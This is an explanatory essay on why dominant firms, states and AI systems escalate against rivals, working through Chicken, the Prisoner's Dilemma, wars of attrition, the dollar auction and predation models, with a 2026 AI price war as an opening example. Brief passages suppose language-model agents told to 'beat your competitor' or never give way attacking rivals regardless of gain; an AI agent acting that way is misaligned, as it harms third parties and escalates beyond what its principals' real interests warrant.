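# Why dominant firms and AI systems escalate against rivals

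## What it means to be too aggressive, and how the explanation can be tested

On 22 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $20 per million output tokens. About an hour later, its rival OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, according to *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (Willison, 2026).

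Economists have long studied aggressive moves between firms, and political scientists between states. AI safety researchers have taken up the subject because companies and governments are racing to build AI, and because AI systems now compete in markets and simulated conflicts themselves. A recurring question is why the stronger side fights as hard as it does. The stronger side, or dominant actor, has an advantage in market share, costs, cash, capability or position in a race. The side behind is the follower. Escalation is a move that requires a greater sacrifice, or does the rival more harm, than the move before it, such as a deeper price cut, a riskier release or an attack. Withdrawal, or exit, means that a rival leaves the market, stops development or concedes the prize.

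The simplest explanation is that dominant actors escalate because they benefit from driving out a rival. A low price alone does not prove this motive. OpenAI may have wanted to push Anthropic out of part of the market, or its model may just have become cheap to run. It is also unclear which company was stronger that day, since both charged the same for their best models.

### The game of Hold or Yield

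Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a game between two rivals, each player must either hold (keep up the pressure) or yield (give ground) without knowing what the other will do. A player that yields alone has withdrawn, but if both yield, they share the prize. Each player's result is called its payoff.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Result for the player | Payoff | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
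|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Yield | Wins the prize alone | W | 4 | 4 |
| Yield | Yield | Shares it | S | 3 | 3 |
| Yield | Hold | Loses it | L | 1 | 0 |
| Hold | Hold | Fights over it | F | 0 | 1 |

(Much of the literature writes T, R, S and P for W, S, L and F, so its S is this table's L.) The gain from exit, W − S, is what a player earns if its rival withdraws minus what it earns if both stay on shared terms. It is 1 in both columns of numbers. The size of the prize alone does not matter here, so a monopoly worth billions gives little reason to fight if half the market is worth nearly as much.

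The two games differ only in how they rank the two worst results. When the order from best to worst is W, S, L, F, the game is Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A fight is the worst result, so a player who expects the rival to hold does better to yield. With the numbers above, holding gains 1 if the rival yields and loses 1 if it does not, so holding is worthwhile only if the player thinks the rival is more likely than not to yield.

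Swapping the last two, so that the order is W, S, F, L, turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Holding now gains 1 if the rival yields (4 instead of 3) and also gains 1 if the rival holds (1 instead of 0). Because holding is better whatever the rival does, it "strictly dominates" yielding, the standard term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The player may want its rival gone, but it would hold even if it knew the rival would stay forever. An observer who sees a firm hold in this game therefore can't tell whether it is trying to drive the rival out.

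An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which both players hold and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each. Chicken has three. In two of them, one side holds and the other yields, and in the third, both choose at random with fixed odds. If the payoffs are the same for both players, they don't determine which side yields.

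"Dominant" can be confusing because it has several meanings in this field. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a dominant strategy, regardless of their strength. A dominant actor may lack a dominant strategy, as it does in Chicken. A payoff-dominant equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium, while a risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for players who are unsure of each other.

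Both columns of the table give the two sides equal payoffs, but the payoffs are unequal in a contest between a strong side and a weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy handles the unequal case by giving each player its own set of four payoffs. Suppose the dominant actor can withstand a fight and has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a fight would ruin the follower, which has the payoffs of Chicken. The dominant actor holds firm, and the follower yields because it knows this will happen. From outside, this looks like a successful campaign to drive out a rival, but the dominant actor would have done the same if the rival had been unable to leave. A rival's exit is therefore poor evidence that the dominant actor was trying to drive it out.

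In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) split the incentive to hold into two parts, which they call greed and fear. Greed is W − S, the gain from exit. Fear is F − L, the amount by which yielding alone is worse than fighting. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) use the same pair in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* and stress that the words refer to differences between payoffs, not to feelings. The signs of the two differences give four games.

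| Game | Greed (W − S) | Fear (F − L) | When holding is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | positive | negative | if the rival yields |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | positive | positive | always |
| Stag Hunt | negative | positive | if the rival holds |
| Harmony | negative | negative | never |

The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who would do best to catch a stag together, but who each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others will turn up. The game matters here because it shows how a fight can start when neither side wants one. Both sides would rather share than win, but each holds because it expects the other to hold.

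### Three senses of "too aggressive"

An actor may be more aggressive than equilibrium predicts, than serves its own interest, or than is good for everyone. People switch between these standards, although they often give different answers about whether an actor is too aggressive.

Laboratory studies usually judge whether players are too aggressive by comparing their behavior with equilibrium, which the experimenter can calculate because he or she sets the payoffs. By this standard, two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma are not too aggressive, however much they harm each other. Outside the laboratory, observers aren't given the payoffs, so any claim that a company was more aggressive than equilibrium predicts depends on a guess about what the company stood to gain.

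Whether aggression serves the actor's own interest depends on what the rival does. A firm whose competitor backs down at every threat can profit by holding out more often than equilibrium predicts. In Chicken, a player who holds out to the end against someone who never yields gets 0, when yielding would have earned 1. Hindsight is a poor way to judge such cases, because a failed bet on the rival's exit may have been sound when the firm made it.

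Whether fighting is bad for everyone depends largely on who counts. Two firms that share a market may be colluding to keep prices above the competitive level, in which case their customers are better off if the firms fight. A half-price model was bad for Anthropic but good for anyone building software on that model. In a race to release something dangerous, outsiders carry part of the risk, so they are better off if the racers hold back. Even if only the two players count, sharing gives the largest total only if 2S is greater than W + L, a condition that Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) impose on every game they analyse in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. The condition can fail when one side is far more efficient than the other, and the weaker side's exit then raises the total.

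### What would support the payoff explanation

Real rivals can answer each other's moves. Suppose two firms share a market, and the dominant one considers a price cut so deep that the follower must either leave or fight back. Let p be the probability that it leaves. The cut then brings pW + (1 − p)F on average, against a certain S without it, so it pays when

p(W − S) > (1 − p)(S − F).

The left side is the gain from exit, weighted by the chance of exit, and the right side is the loss from fighting rather than sharing, weighted by the chance of a fight.

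If this is why dominant actors escalate, their aggression should rise with the gain from exit. With the Chicken numbers above, the cut is worthwhile only if the follower is more than 75 percent likely to leave, but raising W from 4 to 6 lowers that threshold to 50 percent. Aggression should fall when exit is impossible, for example because a government backs the follower, since p is then zero and the cut only turns S into F. Aggression should also rise with the power to force an exit, since ample funds or low costs raise p. This last prediction is specific to the stronger side, because a follower may gain just as much from its rival's exit but lacks the means to force it.

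Testing even the simplest of these is hard because a change in one payoff usually shifts several differences at once. Gächter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Charness and others, who raised the reward for mutual cooperation (S here) and saw more of it. A higher S reduces the gain from exit but also increases the advantage of sharing over fighting, and either change could explain the result. So Gächter and colleagues built eight Prisoner's Dilemmas in which three quantities vary independently: temptation, (W − S)/W; risk, (F − L)/F; and efficiency, (S − F)/S. Students and online workers played them without learning any results between games. In both groups, cooperation decreased with temptation and increased with efficiency, while risk had no significant effect.

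Textbook theory does not predict this. As Kitts and colleagues point out, classical game theory uses only the order of the payoffs, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma holding is the better move however large the temptation. The evidence on temptation is also less settled than that one experiment suggests. Mengel's analysis of 73 games from many studies found the reverse, that risk mattered and temptation did not. When Gächter and colleagues reran the analysis on the 36 games in which sharing gives the largest total, neither had a significant effect. In a later, larger study with 1,993 participants, *The role of payoff parameters for cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Gächter, Lee and colleagues single out as robust the finding that cooperation rises with the advantage of sharing over fighting. No player in these games could leave or had any advantage over the other. The design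 is a good model for testing the gain from exit, but the results show at most that people respond to temptation, which a player can feel without wanting the rival gone.

Kitts and colleagues simulated players on a network who copy their most successful neighbour, and found that some temporary changes in the payoffs representing greed or fear still affected the level of cooperation after those payoffs had returned to their original values. If firms copy each other in this way, today's aggression may reflect a gain from exit that has since disappeared, so comparing it only with current payoffs could also mislead.

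### The rival explanations

Efficiency is the most ordinary of them. A firm whose costs have fallen can cut its price and still earn money on each sale, whether the rival stays or goes. OpenAI attributed its September prices to improvements in inference (running a trained model) and caching (reusing earlier computation), according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. It had attributed its earlier GPT-5.6 price cuts to years of improvement in how it builds and serves models, and to its mission to make AI affordable. A company engaged in predation, which means giving up profit now to drive a rival out in the hope of higher profit later, would say the same. Cost figures would be better evidence than statements, and so would the price after the rival has gone. An efficient firm has no special reason to raise its price then, while a predator must do so to earn back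 what it spent (recoupment). Low costs also make the test of power less reliable, because they make it easier to force a rival out but also make low prices sensible for a firm with no such aim.

Fear of being overtaken can also lead a dominant actor to escalate, but under different conditions. An actor that hopes the follower will exit should press hardest when the follower is weak, while one that fears being overtaken should press hardest when the follower is catching up. The fearful actor should also ease off if it can be sure that the follower will hold back too.

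Payoffs alone may not determine which of these will happen. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma whose players care somewhat about each other's earnings but don't know how much the other cares. If fear outweighs greed, each player is more willing to share the more it expects the other to share, and the same payoffs can support one equilibrium in which everyone shares and another in which everyone holds. Sharing can collapse even when the players' beliefs about each other are correct, if they have too little confidence in those beliefs.

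Competing firms seldom care about each other's earnings, but a shared danger can have a similar effect. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides decide whether to build superintelligent AI, and whoever builds it first may lose control of it. At a low risk of disaster, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a higher risk, it becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other will. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game changes at a risk of 10 percent, no matter how bad it would be to lose to the rival. The essay adds that when the risk is low, the side more likely to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause, even though the other side does not. The leader may therefore be racing because it expects to win, while the follower races out of fear.

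Instructions are a third possible explanation, above all for language-model agents, which are AI systems built on a large language model that choose actions in a game, market or task. An agent told to win may attack a rival even when it gains nothing from the rival's exit. Researchers can test for this by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the words around them. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* has models play two-player games of the kind described above to separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the surrounding story. However, some instructions in effect change the payoffs themselves. "Maximise your profit" leaves them as they are, but "beat your competitor" changes them by making the rival's loss count as a gain.

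The last explanation is that the actor misreads the game. It may get the arithmetic wrong, or hold in a game like Harmony, where yielding is better whatever the rival does. These mistakes should become rarer with practice and clearer rules, and some should lead the actor to yield too much. Misreading a Stag Hunt as a Prisoner's Dilemma is more dangerous, because the actor will hold, and a rival that sees this has good reason to hold too. A dominant actor may also understand the payoffs but overestimate its chance of driving the follower out. It then fights for the gain from exit, as the payoff explanation supposes, but is still more aggressive than its own interest warrants.

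## Games in which one side must give way

Whether a dominant actor benefits from trying to drive out a rival depends on how likely the rival is to leave, and the rival's choice depends on what it expects the dominant actor to do. When both sides reason this way, a dominant actor that would gain more from the rival's exit does not necessarily fight harder. In some equilibria, the larger gain makes the rival fight harder instead.

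In the games below, the stronger side is the one that would gain more by winning or lose less by fighting. Market share alone doesn't make a firm strong in this sense, because a firm with ten times as many customers as its rival loses ten times as much if it sells to all of them at a loss.

### Chicken between unequal players

In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, both sides choose at random. A player will randomise only if holding and yielding are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would simply pick the better one. Let q be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is then worth qF + (1 − q)W on average, and yielding is worth qL + (1 − q)S. The two are equal when

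q = (W − S) / ((W − S) + (L − F)).

The player's own payoffs, on the right, determine q, the rival's probability. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs.

Two equal rivals with W = 10, S = 5, L = 0 and F = −5 each hold with probability 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5, so they fight a quarter of the time. If one side becomes stronger, so that winning alone is worth 20 to it, its gain from exit (W − S) triples from 5 to 15. In the new mixed equilibrium, the weak side holds with probability 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75, while the strong side still holds with probability 0.5 because the weak side's payoffs haven't changed. They now fight 37.5 percent of the time, and the weak side wins alone three times as often as the strong side. The strong side's average payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.25, even though winning is worth more to it than before.

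Few people would expect a real follower to grow bolder because its rival wants the market more. It does so in this equilibrium only because holding and yielding must be equally good for the strong side, and with 20 to win, that is true only if the weak side is very likely to hold. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players needn't toss coins for such odds to arise. If each has small private reasons to lean one way or the other, each can make a firm choice that looks random to its opponent. This makes randomising more plausible, but it gives the weak side no reason of its own to become bolder. The equilibrium is also fragile. If the weak side comes to think that the strong side is even slightly more likely than not to hold, it does better to yield every time, and then the strong side does better to hold every time.

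Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the test of risk dominance to choose between the two equilibria in which one side holds and the other yields. For each equilibrium, the test takes the loss each player would suffer by switching alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is less risky.

When the strong side holds and the weak side yields, the strong side would lose 15 by yielding too (5 instead of 20), and the weak side would lose 5 by holding too (−5 instead of 0). The product of these losses is 75. When the weak side holds and the strong side yields, each would lose 5 by switching, so the product is 25. Risk dominance selects the outcome with the larger product, in which the strong side holds and the weak side yields. This is the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium suggests. It happens because the strong side can tolerate a higher risk that its rival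 will also hold. The strong side does better by holding as long as the chance that the weak side holds is below 75 percent, while the weak side does better by holding only if the chance that the strong side holds is below 50 percent.

Losing less from a fight has the same effect as having more to win. If W is again 10 for both sides, but a fight leaves the strong side at −1 rather than −5, perhaps because it has large cash reserves, the products are 25 and 5. The strong side again holds and the weak side yields, although both now have the same gain from exit. Once one side is ahead, increasing its gain from exit does not change the outcome. Whether the strong side stands to gain 15 or 1,500, it holds and the weak side gives way without a fight.

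### Contests of endurance

Chicken models a single decision, but price wars and races can last for years. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study contests between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) define it as a contest in which conceding becomes less attractive the longer a side has waited, yet each side always does better if the other concedes first.

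*Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives a mixed equilibrium for this game too. Suppose that a side pays c per month to stay in and values the prize at v. Staying for a short extra time dt costs c·dt and wins the prize with probability λ·dt, where λ is the rate at which the rival concedes. The side is indifferent between staying and leaving only if the cost equals the expected gain, v·λ·dt, so λ = c/v. Each side's rate of conceding therefore equals the other side's monthly cost divided by the value the other side places on the prize.

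Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the strong side, which spends 1 a month on fighting, and 50 to the weak side, which spends 5. The strong side then concedes at a rate of 5/50, or 10 percent a month, and the weak side at a rate of 1/100, or 1 percent. The weak side therefore wins 10 contests out of 11, and the average contest lasts about nine months. Over that time the strong side spends about 9 for a 1-in-11 chance of winning 100, and the weak side spends about 45 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning 50, so each spends as much as it expects to win. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) also finds that evenly matched players gain nothing on average from the war, in a model where conditions change at random.

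In the mixed equilibrium, the side with more to win usually loses. Levin finds this odd and suggests that the weaker side would more realistically drop out at once. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky" for the same reason. Immediate exit by either side, weaker or stronger, is also an equilibrium. A player who is sure that the other will fight forever should leave at once, so the other never has to carry out the threat. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that even when each side knows only how much it values the prize itself, there is generally a continuous range of equilibria, some much more favourable to one side than others.

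### Opponents who might never concede

Theorists found a way to choose between these equilibria by supposing that each side sees a small chance, say 1 percent, that the other will never concede, whatever the cost. The longer a side stays in, the more likely it seems to be such a player, because ordinary players drop out along the way. If the strong side concedes at a rate of 10 percent a month, its rival becomes certain after 46 months that it will never leave. The weak side concedes at only 1 percent a month, so it would need 460 months to convince the strong side. Once the weak side is certain that the strong side will never leave, it has no reason to stay, and since it can foresee this, it has reason to leave much earlier. Levin shows that in equilibrium both sides must become certain about each other at the same moment. In this example, that requires the weak side to leave at the very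 start with a probability of about 98 percent.

The weak side is more likely to leave immediately when the contest is more unequal. Suppose each side has the same small probability, z, of being a player that never concedes, and the strong side's ratio of prize to cost is k times the weak side's. Then the weak side leaves immediately with probability 1 − z^(1 − 1/k), a special case of Levin's formula. In the example, the ratios are 100 and 10, so k is 10.

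| Strong side's advantage (k) | Immediate exit if z is 1 percent | Immediate exit if z is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal sides) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 34% | 72% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.99% |

The weak side leaves more reliably when these stubborn players are rarer. *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* (Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, 1986) had already shown that the mere possibility of an irrational opponent can single out the equilibrium in which the weaker side, which may be the less patient one, concedes immediately. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applied the idea to two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom may be a stubborn bargainer who insists on a fixed share. Delay disappears as the chance of meeting such a bargainer shrinks to zero. A bargainer in this model is stronger if its opponent is impatient. It is also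 stronger if it demands less, because the opponent then has more to lose by delaying agreement, so an actor that insists on taking everything weakens its own position.

A player that never concedes can be rational. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1986 model of exit covers two firms in a declining industry, each unsure of the other's costs. Myatt explains that some firms in the model would stay profitable forever even with a competitor, so they have no reason to leave. This complicates the payoff explanation. A dominant firm may be fighting for the gain from the follower's exit, but the follower leaves because it suspects the dominant firm can stay profitable without that gain.

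Myatt's own model separates real from perceived strength. Each player knows how much it values the prize, while its opponent knows only how likely various values are. The player that seems weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, even if it values the prize more. Perceived strength depends mostly on the chance of a very high value, so a player about whom little is known can seem stronger than one with a higher average. Twenty years later, in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), Myatt again found that small differences in perceived strength end the war quickly. An actor that wants its rival gone therefore has good reason to appear to value winning highly, and it may spend heavily on that appearance before any fight begins.

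Theorists disagree about how general these results are. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, argue that adding players who never concede leaves a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much a player might value the prize. Myatt (2005) finds a single equilibrium without such a limit, reasoning that no player who values the prize finitely would fight forever against an opponent who might never concede. The prediction of instant exit is therefore safest when both sides can put an upper limit on the value of winning.

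### Commitment and brinkmanship

A player can also win at Chicken by making itself unable to yield. In an essay on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrates this tactic with an imagined culture in which everyone regards a certain oath as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer under oath wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. The same tactic works in unequal Chicken. If the weak side commits itself to hold before the strong side does, the strong side can no longer win 20. It gets 0 if it yields and −5 if it holds, so it yields.

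If the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. When both do this, neither can back down, and a damaging fight follows even though both players understand the game and have chosen sensibly.

Some actors can commit more easily than others. In one of Schelling's examples, a union that bargains with many employers can credibly say that a concession to one would hurt it with the rest, while an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot. A dominant firm with several smaller rivals is in much the same position as the union. Schelling also suggests, half in jest, that the first driver to get full and visible insurance wins the right of way, since that driver no longer fears a crash and no company will then insure the other. Cash reserves could protect a firm as insurance protects the driver. But weaker parties can commit too. Before a wage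 negotiation, union officials may stir up their members so much that the officials could not accept a lower offer even if they wanted to.

A negotiator can also commit to a position by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the other side can see them. This makes it harder to tell whether aggression comes from instructions or from payoffs. A company that tells an AI agent never to give way may be rationally trying to force a rival out. But if the rival can't see the instruction, it won't be deterred, and a fight becomes more likely.

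Some threats, such as nuclear war, are too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a state can still use such a threat by creating a risk of war that it does not fully control, and raising that risk until the other side gives way. With the payoffs of unequal Chicken, a side that expects its rival to yield unless an accident comes first will accept a risk r as long as rF + (1 − r)W is greater than L. The strong side accepts a risk of up to 80 percent, and the weak side up to about 67 percent. If both know these limits, the weak side should back down before the risk rises at all. If they don't, each has a reason to raise the risk a little further to find out the other's limit, and an accident may happen before either yields.

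### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why the bidding can go past a dollar. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. A would lose 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. B then faces the same choice. Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd at a lively party, where people tend not to start calculating until at least two bids are in.

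A bidder can go past a dollar without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on because of money already spent, although people often use the game to illustrate it. A's 95 cents are gone whether A stays in or not, so A only has to decide whether to pay another 10 cents for a chance of winning a dollar. That makes sense if B is more than 10 percent likely to quit. The same calculation applies when the bids have reached $5. As in the war of attrition, the decision depends on the cost of going on compared with the prize.

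The auctioneer's average takings are a better sign of bidders' error than a single high price. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove that, contrary to what Shubik had supposed, no equilibrium brings the auctioneer more than a dollar on average. A single auction may end far above that, but if takings average more than a dollar, the bidders are bidding more aggressively than they would in equilibrium. They may be overestimating the chance that the other will quit, or they may be chasing their losses. Ødegaard and Zheng also find that a contest between two bidders can use up everything the two could have gained, whereas in other equilibria a third bidder repeatedly outbids the two leaders and all three gain something. Since the dollar is worth the same to every bidder, the game models escalation between equals and gives no basis for predicting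 how a stronger bidder would behave.

### When a long fight makes sense

If one side is clearly stronger and both know it, most of these models predict the weaker side will leave early. Long, costly fights require the sides to be nearly equal in strength or unsure who is stronger. So the gain from a rival's exit is not enough to explain why a dominant actor keeps escalating against a much weaker one. The rival may be stronger than it looks, or think it is. One side may have made a commitment it cannot undo, or the dominant actor may want something other than the rival's exit.

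Models without stubborn players give similar results. Hendricks and colleagues studied economic contests that must end by a fixed date. In most of these, a long fight is an equilibrium only if waiting for the end becomes better than conceding for both sides at the same moment. They would expect this only when the sides are alike. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023), nobody leaves at the start if all the players are identical. Uncertainty can prolong a contest even when the sides differ. *Asymmetric war-of-attrition*, a summary of the biological theory, states that the animal with the higher ratio of value to cost will win, but that the animals may not know which of them that is.

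Real wars only partly fit this model. *What Determines the Duration of War?* applies methods from the study of animal contests to wars between states. Wars lasted longer when the losing side was more powerful, as expected, but also when the winning side was more powerful. This suggests that each side fought until it could no longer bear its losses, without learning much about its opponent. If the two sides had been comparing their strength and acting on the result, wars with more powerful winners should have been shorter.

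The weaker side may also have good reason to keep fighting. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, observe that unequal contests seem to be more common than equal ones, and ask why the weaker player does not concede immediately. In their model, a player must win a series of battles to win the war, so a side that starts behind can improve its position. In some equilibria the two sides fight to the finish, and in others they stop fighting altogether. Competition between AI companies resembles this model more than a single test of endurance, because each new release can change who is ahead.

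## Models of predation, where profit depends on the rival leaving

If a much weaker rival tends to leave early, as most models of endurance predict, a dominant firm should rarely need a long price war to drive it out. Economists who study predation look at how the price war itself affects the rival's prospects. It may cut off the rival's funding, deter other firms from entering, or keep the rival from gaining experience. Depending on the model, the dominant firm is the one with more money, more markets, more experience or lower costs.

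### A sacrifice that pays only if the rival leaves

*The Economics of Predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2014) quotes and builds on an influential definition that the economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed in 1981. A firm engages in predation when it responds to a rival by giving up some of the profit it could have earned with the rival still viable, in order to drive the rival out and then earn extra monopoly profit. So a firm that sells well above cost may still be a predator if a higher price would have earned it more with the rival still in the market. Edlin (2001) also argues that above-cost price cuts can hurt consumers by limiting competition.

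Suppose a firm gives up 10 a period for four periods. If the rival then leaves, the firm earns 8 a period more than it did when they shared the market. With a discount factor of 0.95, money that arrives one period later is worth 95 percent as much. The sacrifice then costs

10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 37,

and if the rival never returns, its exit is worth

8 × 0.95⁴ / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 130.

Predation is profitable if the chance that the rival exits is above 37/130, or about 28 percent. The gain from exit (W − S) is 8 for one period, and the loss from fighting rather than sharing (S − F) is 10. The firm here takes that loss whether or not the rival leaves.

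The result depends heavily on how long the monopoly lasts. If a new rival enters after six periods, the gain is only about 34.5, and predation is unprofitable even if the first rival is certain to leave. Seven periods of monopoly would be just enough if the first rival is certain to leave, but the firm needs 17 if that rival is only 50 percent likely to leave. Predation is also unprofitable if the firm is too impatient. With a discount factor of 0.8, the sacrifice costs about 30, while even a permanent monopoly is worth only about 16.

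The 28 percentage points are the amount by which the price war must raise the chance of exit. If the rival already has a 20 percent chance of leaving for its own reasons, the price war must raise that to 48 percent. In 1997, Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan built this distinction into their own definition of predation. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019) explain in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* that Ordover and Willig compare the firm's price with the one it would choose if the rival were certain to stay. Cabral and Riordan compare it with the price the firm would choose if its pricing had no effect on the rival's chance of leaving, because some rivals would leave anyway.

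Kaplow (2024) points out that recoupment applies to any costly conduct, including harmless conduct. A firm that loses money on a new product, for example, must expect to earn it back. A plan to recover early losses therefore doesn't show whether the firm expects to profit from a rival's exit or from customers who like the product.

Ordover and Willig also applied their definition to new products, arguing that even a genuine improvement can sometimes be anticompetitive. *Debunking Predatory Innovation* rejects their model as "flawed in theory and unworkable in practice". It would be similarly hard to tell whether an AI release that costs more than it earns is predatory, because the company may hope that a rival will give up, or it may just think that customers want the model.

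### Outlasting a rival with less money

The oldest explanation of how a price war forces a rival out is the "long purse", the subject of a 1966 article by Lester Telser. If both firms lose money, the one with more cash can outlast the other. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, explain why economists no longer accept this simple version. Investors should be willing to fund a rival with good long-term prospects, and a predator that expects them to do so has no reason to start the price war.

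A 1990 model by Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein explains why investors may refuse to keep funding a company. They can't observe it closely enough to know whether low profits come from bad management, hidden earnings or a competitor's price cuts. To protect themselves, they provide money in stages and stop after poor results, which gives managers a reason to perform well and repay. A richer competitor can exploit this by cutting its price until the company's results are poor. The company then loses its funding even if it is a sound business.

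Suppose the four-period price war raises the chance of poor results from 30 to 70 percent, and investors always withdraw after poor results. The price war then raises the chance of exit by 40 percentage points, more than the 28 needed to make predation profitable. If investors kept funding half of the companies with poor results, the increase would be only 20 points, and predation would be unprofitable. Investors can therefore protect a company by being lenient, but leniency weakens the pressure on its managers. They also cannot simply promise to forgive losses caused by predation, because they may be unable to recognise it, and proving it in court would be slow and uncertain.

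Bolton and colleagues consider new companies especially vulnerable because their early cash flow is hard to predict. In this model, a firm is strong if it can cover losses without outside funding. A market leader that depends on investors can therefore be as vulnerable as its competitors, while a small firm with a wealthy parent may be safe.

### Fighting one rival to discourage others

In Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game, a chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either fights or shares the market. The chain earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out, 2 if they share the market and 0 if the chain fights. The competitor earns 1, 2 and 0 in the same three cases.

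In the last town, the chain has nobody left to warn, so it does better to share the market than to fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the 19th town would not deter the 20th competitor, and the chain shares there as well. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so all 20 competitors enter, even though fighting the first seems sensible as a warning to the rest. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that a sensible chain would act on it.

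In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small chance of facing a stubborn player changes the result, as it does in the war of attrition. If competitors think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is "tough" and will always fight, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is not tough.

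With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. In the last town, only a tough chain would fight, so the competitor stays out only if it thinks the chain is more than 50 percent likely to be tough. In the town before that, an ordinary chain sometimes fights too, so a 25 percent chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep the competitor out. This threshold halves with each earlier town and falls below 1 percent once seven towns remain. The chain therefore risks entry only in the last six towns, whether it has 20 branches or 100.

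In this model, a firm is strong if it can spread the cost of building a reputation over many markets or many possible future rivals. It may fight hardest against a rival whose exit is worth very little in itself. Someone who looked only at that market would see losses the firm could never recoup there, and might wrongly call the fight a mistake. When the threat of a price war deters rivals, there is no price war to observe.

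A dominant firm can also interfere with what a rival learns about the market, as Bolton and colleagues illustrate with an American coffee dispute. In 1971, Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few eastern cities. General Foods, whose Maxwell House brand had 43 percent of the eastern market, cut its price below average variable cost (the running cost of each unit) only in those cities. In Syracuse it kept the price that low for seven of nine quarters. Procter & Gamble could not tell how well Folger would sell under normal conditions. It was a strong company and never withdrew for good, but it took eight years to complete its eastern expansion. General Foods' internal documents show that delay was its goal. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case because it found that General Foods lacked market power.

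A dominant firm can also cut its price to bluff about its costs. A rival that thinks the firm has become much more efficient may leave rather than face years of low prices. But raising the price afterwards may reveal that the firm's costs never fell and attract the rival back.

In fast-changing industries, a price war can also succeed without driving anyone out of the market. Bolton and colleagues quote Milgrom's observation that it may persuade a newcomer to stop developing new products, because a newcomer that loses money expects lower future profits, whatever it thinks caused the losses.

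### Keeping a rival from learning

In many industries, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, so it may sell below cost just to learn faster, even if it has no rivals. Besanko and colleagues built a model to separate this motive from predation. In each period, two firms compete for one customer, who may buy from neither. A firm's first unit costs 10 to make, and the cost falls by 25 percent with each doubling of experience until it reaches 3.25. After each sale, either firm can leave and receive a small, random payment for its assets.

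A firm that cared only about today's profit would set its price so that marginal revenue (the extra revenue from selling slightly more) equalled its cost, c. In the model, it instead sets

marginal revenue = c − B − rD.

B is the value to the firm of building its own advantage by making the sale and learning from it. D is the value of denying the rival that experience, and r is the chance that the rival would make the sale if the firm did not. The firm charges less when B and D are larger. Part of both B and D comes from making the rival more likely to leave.

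With the same costs and customers, the model has three equilibria. The table compares the most aggressive with the most accommodating.

| | Aggressive | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Price when both firms are new (cost 10) | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's price after one sale (cost 7.50) | 0.08 | 5.34 |
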